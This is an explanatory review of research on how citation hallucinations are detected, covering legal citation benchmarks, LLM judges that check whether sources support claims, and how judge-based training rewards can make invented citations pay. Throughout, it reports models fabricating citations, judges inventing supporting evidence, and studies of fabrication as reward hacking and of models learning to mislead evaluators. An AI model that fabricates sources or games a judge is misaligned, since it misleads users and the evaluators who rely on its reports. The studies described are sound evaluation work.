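*Who Checks the Citations?* presents LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts. Most are excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The errors include invented cases, names that don't match the case at the cited location, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what a court decided.

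The researchers built an agent that can search CourtListener and the web. The agent lists every citation in the text, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the list after each action, for up to 30 steps. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, with similar tools. The table shows the results for the same models with and without tools.

| Model | Errors caught, no tools | Flags that were right, no tools | Errors caught, agent | Flags that were right, agent |
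|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 25.3% | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 31.5% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 14.9% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Tools helped every model find more errors, but Gemini and Qwen also raised proportionally more false alarms. GPT-5 caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more errors, but its flags were right much more often. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are faulty, far more than in a typical brief, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in practice.

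An agent can work around some of the gaps in CourtListener. GPT-5 used other searches to confirm 40 of the 132 correct citations missing from the database. It also needlessly repeated a citation look-up in 39.7% of the texts. Running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors the researchers examined.

When they worked as agents, all but the smallest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors for all of them to catch, and even GPT-5 caught only 52.8%. Official page numbers for many cases are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and 19.9% of the court opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A more capable model would face the same limit unless it had access to better records.

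## How can an automated evaluation check that a source supports the claim?

Once an evaluator has found the cited source, an LLM judge usually checks for support by comparing the claim with the source's text. It does this well when the source is about something else entirely, and much less well when the source covers the right subject but lacks the claimed fact or states a weaker version of it.

### How the method developed

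The present method combines ideas from several earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, trace the idea of checking a statement against its identified sources to AIS, a framework from 2023. ALCE, a benchmark from the same year, scores long answers on the quality of their citations as well as on correctness. FActScore, also from 2023, breaks a long text into short "atomic" facts and checks them one by one. ALCE and FActScore both worked with fixed collections of documents, as Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*

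SAFE, from 2024, added web search. For each fact, a model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the fact.

SAFE's search tool returns only short extracts from each page. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a particle physics claim that SAFE rejected because the extracts showed only a general review of the subject. A judge that opened the review found the supporting passage. An ambiguous extract can also make a false claim look confirmed. Newer systems therefore open the cited source.

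### The check step by step

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues built a system for checking long research reports (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026), and Fan and colleagues built one for conversations. Both systems follow roughly the same six steps, and each step can introduce errors.

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Software can split the text into sentences, or a model can extract single facts. A sentence may contain several facts, of which the source supports only some. Fan and colleagues tell their judge to fail a claim if any part lacks support. Their extractor also takes only claims that have a citation, so an uncited invention doesn't affect the score.

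2. **Pair each claim with its citation.** Onweller and colleagues use software that recognizes links, footnotes and numbered references. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This matches how models often cite, but if the source was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones will probably fail. Pairing also causes trouble when a claim needs two sources together, because neither supports it alone.

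3. **Fetch the full text.** Paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts can all prevent this. Onweller and colleagues count such a link as not working. The legal prompt that Fan and colleagues use does the opposite, and does not count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem prevents verification. Its examples of technical problems include "page not found" errors, which an invented address can also produce. An evaluator should report these cases separately.

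4. **Select passages.** A long document may not fit in the judge's prompt. Fan and colleagues divide it into blocks and use a model that measures similarity of meaning to pick the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. If the key sentence is in a footnote or table that the selection misses, the judge will reject a good citation. If the selection misses an exception stated later in the document, the judge may accept a bad one. Saving the selected passages lets a person find out which happened.

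5. **Judge support.** The judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the passages. Onweller and colleagues use a score of 1 for support and 0 for everything else, so a source that contradicts the claim gets the same score as one that doesn't mention it. Separate labels would keep that information.

6. **Aggregate the verdicts.** The usual score is the share of claim-citation pairs with support. An answer with 60 citations then counts for twelve times as much as one with five, so an evaluator comparing answers should also calculate a score for each.

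Onweller and colleagues used their system to check reports by 14 models with web search. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Links that worked | Sources on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

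Citations in these reports usually link to a working page on the right subject, but the page may not support the claim. When the researchers let the models do more research by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer reports might also contain more passages where one citation follows several sentences, which would lower the score because of the pairing rule.

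### A judge that opens the cited papers

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A model answers each question with citations in the text, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead of checking citations, so the results below exclude programming.

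The judge, GPT-5-mini, checks whether each claim's reference is real and correctly described, and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The system searches for evidence in up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. If the judge still can't produce a verdict, a model with its own web search takes over.

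One claim cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct in every detail, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. An existence check would pass this citation, and so might a judge that saw only the title.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking about 120 claims from ten answers about research. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automated judges agreed with the students' consensus.

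| Comparison | Is the reference real? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge came closest to the students' verdicts on whether a source supports the claim, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But its lead of three percentage points amounts to about four claims, so a larger sample could easily change the ranking. In a second test, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 86% of those on support.

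Most disagreements about support were about how strict to be. One answer credited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck with advice on guiding physics learners, and gave sample questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge failed the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions. The students who assessed the claim accepted the questions as an illustration of the book's advice. An evaluator can reduce such disagreements by stating in the prompt whether a fair paraphrase or an added example counts as supported.

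The next table shows the share of claims that failed. The last two columns split the failures on research questions into those with a faulty reference and those with a real reference that did not support the claim. The last column is the overall failure rate on research questions minus the rate for faulty references.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Research: faulty reference | Research: real source, no support |
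|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the faulty references for both models. But it barely reduced GPT-5.2's use of real sources with invented details, which affected nearly half of its research claims with or without search. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading them more carefully.

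These rates come from deliberately difficult questions. Half of the research questions, for instance, are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations. Everyday questions would probably produce fewer failures.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

In July 2026, Leung and colleagues tested how well eight LLM judges could tell whether a cited source supports a claim. They generated a long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. The system by Onweller and colleagues then divided the report into 624 claim-citation pairs.

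One altered claim defines a Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

According to the reference labels, the link worked in 98.4% of pairs and the source was relevant in 79.3%, but the source supported the claim in only 18.4% (115 pairs). The researchers kept the share of supported claims low on purpose, so it doesn't show how often sources support claims in ordinary reports. The added errors don't fully explain the low share, because about 40% of the claims were unaltered and many of those must have lacked support too.

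Five measures describe how a judge performs. Let A be the number of supported pairs it accepts, B the number of unsupported pairs it accepts, and C the number of supported pairs it rejects.

False acceptance rate = B / all unsupported pairs

False rejection rate = C / all supported pairs

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

Cohen's kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Pass-rate drift = share of pairs the judge accepts − share that are supported

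In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the judge's actual agreement with the labels and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with either kind of error, but doesn't show which kind caused the fall. Positive drift means the judge is too lenient overall, and negative drift means it is too strict.

Leung and colleagues report F1 and kappa for each judge. These scores and the number of supported pairs together determine the error rates and drift in the table.

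| Judge | F1 | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection | Drift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | 14% | 18% | +8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 10% | 20% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 0.653 | 10% | 19% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 0.649 | 5% | 33% | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 3% | 32% | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 3% | 37% | −4.6 |
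| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.615 | 2% | 45% | −6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | 2% | 47% | −6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more unsupported pairs (71 versus 10) and Gemini rejected more supported ones (52 versus 21). Gemini would therefore suit an evaluator who wants to keep bad citations out of a legal brief, while GPT-5.4-mini would suit one who wants to avoid penalizing good citations.

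Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is rejecting good citations, and every judge has a higher rate of false rejection than of false acceptance. But the test has many more unsupported pairs than supported ones, so the three most lenient judges make more than twice as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections.

These errors can greatly distort a measured support rate. If a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, an evaluator can correct for them:

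True support rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

Onweller and colleagues measured a support rate of 47.7% for GPT-5.4's reports. The true rate would be about 50% if their judge had GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, and about 86% if it had Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both estimates are unreliable because the error rates come from one doctored report, but the gap between them shows why a support rate means little without the judge's error rates on similar material.

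Six LLM judges also helped make the reference labels by labeling every pair for relevance and support. A human reviewer then examined all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. A reviewer who sees six matching verdicts may be inclined to accept them, so mistakes that all six models share could remain in the labels.

Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the six labelers, which may have raised their scores. Opus had the highest F1 for support over the full set. On the disputed cases, its F1 fell to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.780, the highest of the eight. The confidence intervals for support overlap across all eight judges, so the test doesn't show that any one of them is best.

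Relevance caused more disagreement than support because the relevance prompt overlapped with the support prompt. It asks whether the page covers the same topic as the claim and whether it provides supporting information. For the Taylor-series claim, the page covers the topic but doesn't provide supporting information. All eight judges accepted fewer sources as relevant than were relevant according to the reference labels. An evaluator can avoid this problem by limiting the relevance prompt to the topic.

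### The right case but the wrong page

In the test by Leung and colleagues, judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest added errors and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. Verma found much lower rejection rates when the claim was unchanged and only the cited page was wrong.

Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered them, so that some cited an unrelated case and others cited the right case but the wrong page. For citations with a page number, the LLM judge saw only the text of that page and had to decide whether it supported the claim.

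Across 14 model configurations, LLM judges caught 93% to 100% of citations to unrelated cases. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The true rates for wrong pages may be slightly higher, because another page of the same case sometimes supports the claim by chance. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample of original and altered citations agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

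The judges seem to have accepted many wrong pages because the pages were on a related subject, and they also invented evidence. In one example, the claim quotes a court on the need to read statements in context, but the page describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence it doesn't contain. GPT-5 invented evidence in this way for about two thirds of the wrong citations it accepted.

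Ordinary software could catch many of these errors. Most of the altered citations were for direct quotations, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words did not appear on the page. An evaluator can search the page for the quotation before calling the judge, but the search needs to allow for small differences such as omitted words. The same search can check any quotation the judge uses to justify its verdict.

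Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judge to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. The table shows the results for three LLM judges on court opinions.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught, ordinary prompt | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Good citations rejected, ordinary prompt | Good citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
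| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

With the strict prompt, all 14 configurations caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good citations. Verma concludes that the prompt makes judges more suspicious in general. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but Opus became better at telling wrong pages from good citations: the share of wrong pages it caught rose by 15 points, while the share of good citations it rejected rose by only one.

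### Claims that are stronger than their sources

A source may support only a weaker version of the claim. For example, a study reporting that a drug is associated with a side effect doesn't support the claim that the drug causes it. The study is real and concerns the right drug and side effect, so a judge that only checks whether the topics match will probably accept the citation.

Wang and colleagues built ForceBench to test whether judges notice such overstatements. Each item has one source passage and two claims. The passage fully supports the first claim, while the second is slightly stronger. The benchmark covers five kinds of overstatement:

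| What changes | What the source supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of up to 40% of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Taking it results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a medieval plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial result for children with prolonged seizures | The same result for patients in general |
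| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
| Number | Each Ebola patient typically infects about 1.5 to 2 others | Each patient infects 2 others |

Two research assistants checked whether the source supported the claim in every item, regardless of whether the claim was true. For example, a source that says only that men "may" have been more susceptible to the plague doesn't establish that they were, even if they were.

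A judge should score the supported claim higher than the overstated one. The main measure counts how often it fails to do so:

Violation rate = share of pairs where score(overstated) ≥ score(supported)

Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) each scored 198 pairs. With an ordinary prompt that asked whether the passage supports the claim, the violation rate was 47.2%. When the prompt asked whether the passage justifies the claim exactly as worded, the rate fell to 24.5%. Listing the five kinds of overstatement gave the same rate, so the list seems unnecessary. A prompt with irrelevant criteria, such as fluency, raised the rate to 50.9%, which suggests that the improvement came from asking about the claim's strength and not just from a longer prompt.

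Nearly all the violations under the better prompt were ties, in which the judges gave both claims the same score. Each score was either 1 or 0. The judges ranked the pair correctly in 75.5% of the 792 comparisons, and the supported claim's average lead was 0.754, so they can have preferred the overstated claim in only about one comparison.

A tie can mean that the judge accepted both claims, including the overstated one, or that it rejected both, including the accurate one. The violation rate counts both kinds of tie alike, so it doesn't show how often a judge would accept an overstatement. Wang and colleagues also selected passages in which a small change of wording matters, so the rates are not typical of ordinary citations.

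Judges found changes of relation easiest to spot, probably because words such as "causes" stand out. They had more trouble with changes in numbers, dates and certainty. An evaluator could ask the judge to write the strongest claim that the passage supports, then compare it with the answer. The ForceBench prompt that lists the kinds of overstatement includes this step, but the study didn't test it separately.

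### Support as one item on a longer list

Evaluators often check source support alongside other requirements, such as whether a report gives a certain figure or follows a citation format. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLM judges check such requirements one at a time. For each of the 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench, people decided whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one requirement.

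The best of 18 judges did about as well as the human annotators. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the annotators had 94.5%. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%.

These scores are much better than those on citation support, but the task is different. A RuVerBench judge has to find something in the report and doesn't open the sources, so a report can meet a requirement to state a certain figure even if the cited source gives a different one. A good score on RuVerBench therefore isn't evidence that a judge can check citations.

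The judges' mistakes are still relevant to support checks. Some judges accepted a requirement that the text only partly met, while others added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. A judge's strictness also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but lenient on research reports. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one kind of text will hold on another.

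The three leading judges also made different mistakes. On research reports, their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1%. Running two judges and sending their disagreements to a person should therefore catch many errors that a single judge would miss.

When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements in one prompt, every judge they tested did worse on coding records, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

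### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

A judge may give the right verdict without using the source. It can accept a well-known claim from parametric knowledge, even when the cited page doesn't mention it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the evidence.

In a September 2026 study, a model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It labels the claim as supported or refuted and lists the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for a total of four rounds of deletions. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information".

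The table shows results on FEVER, a set of claims that people checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns show how much of the original accuracy remained after the deletions. A lower figure is better, because the model no longer has the evidence for its original verdict.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
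| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but their results only partly support this. After one sentence is deleted, others in the document may still support the claim, so a model can be right to keep its verdict. After four deletions, Gemini and Qwen had dropped nearly all of their verdicts. The conclusion fits Llama and GPT-4o-mini better, at least on FEVER, but on a set of scientific claims GPT-4o-mini kept only about 1% of its accuracy after four deletions. All of these models are small or old.

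Accuracy can be misleading. The fine-tuned Llama was right about 96% of the time, but its verdicts hardly changed when the evidence was removed. Memory may not fully explain this. The researchers left out claims labeled "not enough information", so the model never saw that answer during ordinary fine-tuning and may have learned not to give it.

To correct this, the researchers trained another version on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, where the right answer was always "not enough information". This version almost always changed its verdict when the evidence was removed. Its accuracy on FEVER was about the same, but on claims about climate change it was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

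An evaluator can run a similar test on any judge that checks whether sources support claims. The evaluator takes claim-source pairs that the judge accepted, preferably with well-known claims, and deletes the supporting passage from each source. A person should confirm that the remaining text doesn't support the claim in other words before the judge gives a new verdict. If the judge still accepts the citation, it is not relying on the source.

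### When the source is wrong

Even a perfect support check can't establish that a claim is true. Suppose an answer gives Arvenia's old notice period of thirty days and cites a landlords' website that still lists it. The source supports the claim, so the citation should pass, even though the answer is out of date. A retracted paper or a careless news report can cause the same problem.

Checking each claim only against its cited source also hides disagreement between sources. An answer may cite the only study that found a benefit from a treatment and leave out ten that found none. Its claim that a study found a benefit would pass, because the judge reads only the cited study.

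To judge whether the claim is true, an evaluator has to run a separate search for evidence beyond the cited source, consider how reliable each source is, and give a separate verdict.

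## What do models learn when such a judge rewards them?

Using a judge's scores as a training reward makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so if the judge gives credit for invented citations, the model can learn to invent more. Published experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. When researchers rewarded checked citations instead, models' claims seem to have become better supported, although most of the evidence for this comes from other LLM judges.

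### From verdict to reward

Developers often give a judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, turn the verdicts into a reward with this formula:

Reward = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights, but the divisor is the sum of only the positive weights.

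Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for a correct answer and 3 for citing a source. A correct answer without a source earns 7/10, or 0.7. The same answer with an invented source earns 1.0 if the judge accepts the citation.

Many systems then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several answers by the same model to one question:

Advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

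Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the answer's advantage is Rᵢ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If three correct answers without a source earn 0.7 and a fourth with an invented source earns 1.0, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The update therefore favors the answer with the invented source over the honest ones, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

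### When fabrication pays

Suppose a model knows no source for a claim, so it can either leave the citation out or invent one. Let p be the probability that an invented citation passes, b the reward it gains over leaving the citation out, and c the reward it loses if the judge catches it. The expected gain from inventing one is:

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when:

p > c / (b + c)

In the rubric above, b is 0.3. A model caught inventing a source scores 0.7, the same as if it had cited nothing, so c is zero. Inventing a source therefore raises the expected score if it has any chance of passing. Even if the judge catches 95% of invented sources, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.

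With an added criterion worth −6 points for inventing a source, an answer that gets caught scores (7 − 6)/10 = 0.1, so c is 0.6 and the threshold rises to 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Inventing a source then lowers the expected score by 0.15 if half of all inventions pass and raises it by 0.12 if 80% pass.

A penalty can also discourage real citations, because judges reject some of them. If a real citation passes with probability q, including it pays only when q is also above the threshold. The penalty therefore works as intended only if:

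p < c / (b + c) < q

At the rates reported in *HALLMARK*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search would meet this condition with a 67% threshold, since it passed 8% of faulty references and 84% of real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed only 30% of real references, so a model trained with it as the judge would learn to leave out real citations too.

Another remedy is to reward honest refusals. The method in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards correct statements with appropriate citations and, in a second stage, correctly declining unanswerable questions. If declining earns d, inventing a citation has the higher expected reward only when p > (c + d)/(b + c). In the example without a penalty, a reward of 0.1 for declining would raise the threshold from 0 to 33%.

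These calculations treat p as fixed, but a model can learn which fabrications pass. In Verma's legal test, judges caught nearly every citation to an unrelated case but missed many citations to the wrong page of the right case. Training against such a judge would favor wrong-page citations, so the judge's average error rate could understate the incentive to fabricate.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In Naboulsi's summary, standard training and evaluation reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, so a model does best by guessing even when it has no basis for its answer. The paper attributes hallucination to both this incentive and a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't include an experiment that separates the two.

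### Fabrication before and after post-training

In a study published in November 2026, Naboulsi asked whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to remember an obscure source and can't remember one that doesn't exist, so a model that merely lacks knowledge should behave similarly on both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that reward hacking would instead make fabrication rise fastest on questions about obscure works.

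Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. Four came from each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, and OLMo 2 13B. Each set of four included a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and three post-trained versions: one fine-tuned on example answers, one further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fabricated.

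On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with fabricated citations rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final versions, and it also rose steeply on the other questions. Part of the rise came from models citing more often. The share of OLMo 2's answers that included a citation rose from 5.3% for the base model to 76.3% for the final version.

The increase in fabrication was not concentrated on obscure questions, contrary to the prediction. The odds of fabrication rose by a factor of 2.41 per training stage, and this factor was only 1.09 times as large for obscure questions as for well-known ones (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size, so Naboulsi added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detection was 83%, and the ratio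 between obscure and well-known questions fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the reward explanation. The odds of fabrication were 10 times as high as in base models after fine-tuning on example answers, and 17 times as high at both later stages. This fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples and uses no judge's score. A reward could still have contributed indirectly if somebody chose the examples because they looked well sourced, but the study did not test this.

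### What happens when the prompt requests citations

The clearest result came from changing the prompt while keeping the same models. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
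| Original 12, base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Original 12, post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| All 15, base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| All 15, post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

For the original twelve checkpoints, the request changed fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models (39.5 + 8.3). With fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. Both figures include Naboulsi's correction for fabricated references that the database look-up had wrongly accepted. Without that correction, the difference for the original twelve is 33.5 points.

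A longer answer has more room for citations, so a third prompt requested an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when the prompt requested citations than when it requested only length (12.6 points without the correction).

The fall in fabrication among base models is less convincing. The original three mostly stopped citing anything when asked for sources, so their lower rates don't show that they became more careful. The Qwen2.5 72B base model did the opposite, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, which Naboulsi could not explain.

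Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern. A post-trained model has learned to follow instructions, so if it is asked for two sources and can't look any up, it may invent them even if no judge ever rewarded it for doing so. The number of citations also matters. When Naboulsi held it constant in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Some of that drop occurs simply because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one.

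Other studies also found that asking for references changes how models cite, but they don't settle why. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request any, so every fabrication in that audit followed a request. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) varied how strictly a prompt demanded references from GPT-OSS-20B. Under lenient rules, the model tended to give no DOIs. When the prompt demanded exactly three, the model tended to supply the right number in the right form, with hedges, but the references were not trustworthy. The automatic checks covered number and form, not whether each DOI led to the right paper, so the experiment can't give a fabrication rate, but it does show how a model can satisfy a rule that counts references without supplying good ones.

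A prompt can also make models cite less often. When Naboulsi told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9% of their answers contained at least one citation, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

### Inside the model and inside the evaluator

In the third experiment, Naboulsi looked for a sign of fabrication inside Tülu 3 8B by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained on some of the model's citations could distinguish real from fabricated ones on other questions, scoring 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on true and false general statements scored 0.434 on the citations, which was indistinguishable from chance.

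The model's activity therefore contains information related to fabrication, and question difficulty did not explain it. This doesn't mean the model knows a citation is fake. The result also comes from a compressed copy of the smallest model, because the budget did not cover the planned test on a 70B model.

The fourth experiment tested whether a careless evaluator would prefer post-trained answers. Naboulsi built a preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations, whether their format was conventional, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible. After training on Tülu 3 answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2's base and final versions. It chose the final version's answer 85.8% of the time.

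The judge preferred the final version's answers almost entirely because they cited more. In the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, its preference for the final version fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. The experiment supports the idea that a judge could reward more citations, but not the idea that convincing-looking details would fool it.

Real judges may not have this preference, since those that Hou and colleagues studied did not generally reward a higher citation count. But a reward model trained on public votes like those in Search Arena could learn it.

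Naboulsi's answer to the original question is "possibly, but not proven". The study compared models from successive stages of training but never changed the reward, so it can't show that a reward caused the fabrication. It also didn't test closed models or models with search. In the closest earlier result Naboulsi cites, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators without being trained to. That makes the reward explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following as the cause here.

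### Training with citation checks

Rewarding models for checked citations might reduce fabrication, if rewarding them for unchecked ones encourages it. The idea is not new. According to Leung and colleagues, WebGPT learned from people's preferences between cited answers, and a 2022 system used a separate model to decide whether each quoted passage supported the claim.

Some newer systems don't need a judge's opinion. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to search for the paper cited in a published passage. The model must choose one of the papers it retrieves, and it earns the reward only if the passage's author cited that paper. It gets no reward for inventing a paper, but it also gets none for choosing a different paper that supports the passage equally well. If the author cited the wrong paper, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

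Training for research reports usually needs a judge, and citations may be only a small part of the score. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, combine four scores:

Reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

With these weights, a report can make up for weak citations with better content.

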